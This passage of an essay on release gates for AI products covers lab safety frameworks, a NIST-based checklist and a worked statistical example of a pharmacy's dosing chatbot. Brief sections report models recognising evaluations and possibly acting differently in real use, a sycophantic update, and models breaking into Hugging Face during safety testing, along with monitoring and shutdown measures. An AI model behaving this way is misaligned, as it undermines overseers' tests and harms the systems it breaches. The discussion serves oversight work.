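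In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on risk reports and includes a procedure for outside review, separate recommendations for the whole industry, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

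Google DeepMind requires a governance body to approve a documented safety case before a model's wide release, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for its thin section on governance and for relying on the company's own judgement. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from February 2025, likewise leaves the release decision to the company's own executives.

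A wrong dose for one child falls far below all these thresholds, though the companies have other checks for ordinary harms. OpenAI runs separate safety evaluations before a launch and keeps a broader incident response plan. Google (2026) describes launch reviews for applications built on its models, separate from the forum that approves the models themselves. But a developer can't test every product that other companies will build. The pharmacy needs its own release gate because the fault was in its own document search, and the chatbot would have given the wrong dose even if the model had passed every test in its developer's policy.

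### Nine conditions

The middle column of this table comes from the NIST profile. The right-hand column is inferred from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and goes further than NIST does.

| Condition | What NIST suggests | What the incidents add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and misuse | Document expected uses, foreseeable misuse and past incidents | Try the misuse before users do |
| Tests with limits | Set minimum thresholds for release | Set a limit for each serious harm before testing |
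| Red teaming | Use testers who didn't build the system, including experts in its subject | Let a specific objection pause the release |
| Open log entries | Track near misses; document trade-offs | Have a named person resolve or accept each entry |
| Logs and user reports | Give users clear ways to send feedback; keep version histories | Save the final prompt, versions and routing for each answer |
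| Rollback and off switch | Make sure staff can deactivate the system; practise the response | Time the drill; list known faults in the version to restore |
| Staffed response | Check that responders have the right skills and training | Have someone on call whenever the product is available |
| Staged release | Consider releasing in stages | Write down what will stop each stage |
| Updates | Reassess after further training or after adding a document search | Include prompts, routing and routine maintenance |

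Foreseeable misuse is often the easiest condition to check. The NIST profile listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as a risk of generative AI in July 2024, 17 months before X let users alter other people's photographs with Grok, so anyone who had read the list would have known to test for them.

Companies should set release thresholds before they see the test results. If a team learns that its chatbot answers 96% of dose questions correctly before choosing a threshold, 95% will look reasonable. Each serious harm also needs its own threshold, because a model can fail every medical question and still have an acceptable score on an average like the one in China's standard.

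For red teaming, NIST distinguishes specialists from members of the public and suggests that a company may need both. A pharmacist, for example, knows which drug combinations are dangerous, while a parent describing a sick child may leave out details that a pharmacist would always give. NIST prefers testers who didn't develop the system, since developers tend to test a product the way they designed it to work.

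An open log entry doesn't have to stop a release forever. NIST describes four responses to a risk: reduce it, avoid it, transfer it or accept it. If a risk exceeds the company's own limit, NIST leaves only the first three. A manager could therefore accept the risk that the chatbot sometimes gives clumsy answers, but not the risk that it recommends a dangerous dose. When a manager accepts a risk, the log should record their name and reasons.

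This condition also depends on staff being able to add entries. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues only in September 2026, when it disclosed six more incidents.

An off switch can work very quickly once someone decides to use it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. Microsoft allows an hour between declaring an incident and taking the first containment step. A drill should time both the decision and the shutdown, because in most of the incidents at OpenAI and xAI the decision took far longer.

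The timing of a release also matters. xAI made its faulty Grok update late at night, and OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic update on a Friday. Releasing on a Tuesday morning takes no extra work and gives responders several working days to notice a fault before the weekend.

Updates need the same gate because they caused most of the faults at these companies. OpenAI's framework is weaker on this point, since it says OpenAI "may" run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. A company that changes its software daily can't practically check all nine conditions every time. It could run a short core test automatically after each change, and repeat the full gate for a new model, prompt, document search or group of users.

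### The pharmacy's release decision

The invented pharmacy chain now wants to offer its chatbot to customers. Engineers have fixed the search that sometimes ignored a syrup's strength, and the chatbot has since answered the original question correctly 3,000 times. But customers will ask about other medicines, in their own words, with no pharmacist nearby.

The pharmacy expects 2,000 dose questions a day and requires 95% confidence that the chatbot will give no more than one wrong dose a day. It collects 600 real questions from customers who phone its shops, asks the chatbot each one once, and finds no wrong doses.

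Even after 600 correct answers in a row, the chatbot's true error rate could be as high as 0.5%, which would mean 10 wrong doses a day. If the chatbot gets a fraction *p* of doses wrong, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small error rates, it is very close to 3/*n*, which here is 3/600.

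| Correct answers in a row | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong doses a day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.1 (one every ten days) |

The pharmacy therefore needs about 6,000 correct answers in a row to meet its limit. If one is wrong, the highest plausible error rate rises to about 0.08%, or 1.6 wrong doses a day, and the chatbot fails.

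The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The test questions resemble the ones customers will ask.
- Each question is an independent trial.
- Whoever checks the answers recognises every wrong dose. If the checker misses one in five, 600 apparently correct answers allow an error rate of about 0.6% instead of 0.5%.
- The product doesn't change after the test.

The first two assumptions explain why the pharmacy can't count its 3,000 earlier replays towards the total. Those replays used only 30 wordings of one question. If one wording in 50 always led to a wrong dose, a set of 30 would include none of those wordings about 55% of the time, and replaying the set wouldn't reveal them. Replays measure only how much the chatbot's answers to the same question vary by chance, so the pharmacy needs new questions to measure how well it handles different customers.

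The director then goes through all nine conditions.

| Condition | What the pharmacy has | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and misuse | A list of uses and likely mistakes, such as giving a child two products that contain the same drug | Yes |
| Tests with limits | 600 correct answers; the limit requires 6,000 | Not for doses |
| Red teaming | Two outside pharmacists and ten parents found that the chatbot read a weight in pounds as kilograms; engineers fixed this before the 600-question test | Yes |
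| Open log entries | "Customers' own wording" is still open, and the director won't accept it | Not for doses |
| Logs and user reports | A practice complaint reached the duty pharmacist in eight minutes | Yes |
| Rollback and off switch | Staff turned off dose answers in 12 minutes; the earlier version still confuses syrup strengths, so customers would get a phone number instead | Yes |
| Staffed response | A pharmacist is on call from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., but the chatbot runs all night | Not at night |
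| Staged release | 5% of customers first, with written stopping rules | Yes |
| Updates | The contract requires the model's developer to give 30 days' notice of changes; every new version repeats the tests | Yes |

The director refuses to let the chatbot give doses directly to customers. A pharmacist answers those questions. The chatbot may answer 5% of customers between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. when they ask about opening hours, stock or how to store medicines.

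The pharmacy can use those conversations to finish the test. The chatbot drafts an answer to each dose question without showing it to the customer. The pharmacist works out the dose before seeing the draft, because someone who reads a confident answer first may agree with it. Software then compares the two answers. With 5% of customers, the pharmacy would get about 100 dose questions a day, so it would take 60 days to reach 6,000. The count starts again if a draft is wrong or engineers change anything that affects doses.

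This is slow, and the limit is still open to criticism. One wrong dose a day is the highest plausible rate, not a forecast, but at that rate about 365 families a year would get a wrong dose. To be equally confident of no more than one a year, the pharmacy would need about 2.2 million correct answers in a row. Software could generate that many questions and check the answers, but the questions would be variations on ones the pharmacy had already thought of.

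At that point it makes more sense to change the product than to keep testing it. The model could ask for the child's age and weight and the medicine's name and strength. Ordinary software could then look up the dose in a table that a pharmacist has checked, so the model could no longer invent a volume. The model might still misunderstand a weight, so the pharmacy would have to test for that, but the product could show the parent the details to confirm.

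### Models that suspect a test

A test also predicts little if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues cite cases of models detecting that they were being evaluated. Those models may behave differently with users, but the cases don't prove that they do.

It is hard to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Suppose a model considers that it might be in a test in 96% of cases. Testers would have only four cases in every 100 to compare with the rest, and even in those four, the model may have had a suspicion it didn't express.

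The problem matters less for the pharmacy than for the developer of an AI agent. The pharmacy's chatbot gave a wrong dose because its search dropped a word, which would happen whether or not the model recognised a test. But an agent with access to other companies' systems might avoid a forbidden action in an obvious test and take it in real use. A release gate for such an agent should limit what the agent can reach, so that safety doesn't depend only on a test score.

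*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report by the British government's AI Security Institute drawing on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. If audits become less reliable, companies will have to get more of their evidence from monitoring and investigation, which both depend on the logs that the gate requires.

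Testing can also cause harm. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. A gate just before public release would have come too late to prevent this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI has since proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue certain training runs on their most advanced models, though it concedes that such documents can't yet match those in aviation or nuclear power. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now also trains models without internet access and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

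### Strict gates or gradual release

One could argue that all this testing is misplaced effort. Tests miss faults that real use reveals, as Anthropic found when its evaluations failed to show the decline users were complaining about. A company might do better to release a product to a few people, watch closely and expand only if nothing goes wrong. Delaying release also does harm, because some parents will guess the dose instead.

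Gradual release reduces harm, but it can also leave a developer with too few reports to detect a problem. Suppose the pharmacy had let the chatbot give doses to 5% of customers, and the true error rate was 0.5%. Over a week, about 700 questions would produce three or four wrong doses, compared with 70 in a full launch. But if families noticed and reported only one wrong dose in five, the pharmacy would have about a 50% chance of receiving no reports that week. It might then conclude that the chatbot was safe and offer it to everyone.

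Gradual release therefore works only if the company can detect the harm. OpenAI's small trial of the April 2025 update failed because it measured users' approval and not sycophancy. Companies also must decide how long each stage should last, and NIST still lists the right frequency of monitoring as an open question.

Close monitoring can also take a lot of computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the company needs. Strict testing takes time, and some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with models before release. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to cut both, which is a good reason to set the release conditions before setting a launch date.

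The best choice depends mainly on how serious the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and who bears the risk. A strict limit makes sense for a wrong dose, because an overdose may do lasting damage. It also makes sense for sexualised images of real people, because the people shown never agreed to a trial and a company can't recall every copy. For a chatbot that has become slightly too flattering, a staged release with the right measurements will probably reveal more than another month of offline tests, and the company can reverse the change before it does much damage.

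The release decision also depends on what people would do without the product. The pharmacy's customers can phone a pharmacist, so they lose little if the chatbot starts answering dose questions 60 days later. In a region with no pharmacist or telephone advice line, the same delay could leave parents guessing at doses, and a health service there might reasonably accept a higher error rate than the pharmacy. The service would need evidence that the chatbot makes fewer dangerous mistakes than parents would on their own, which a test of the chatbot alone can't provide.
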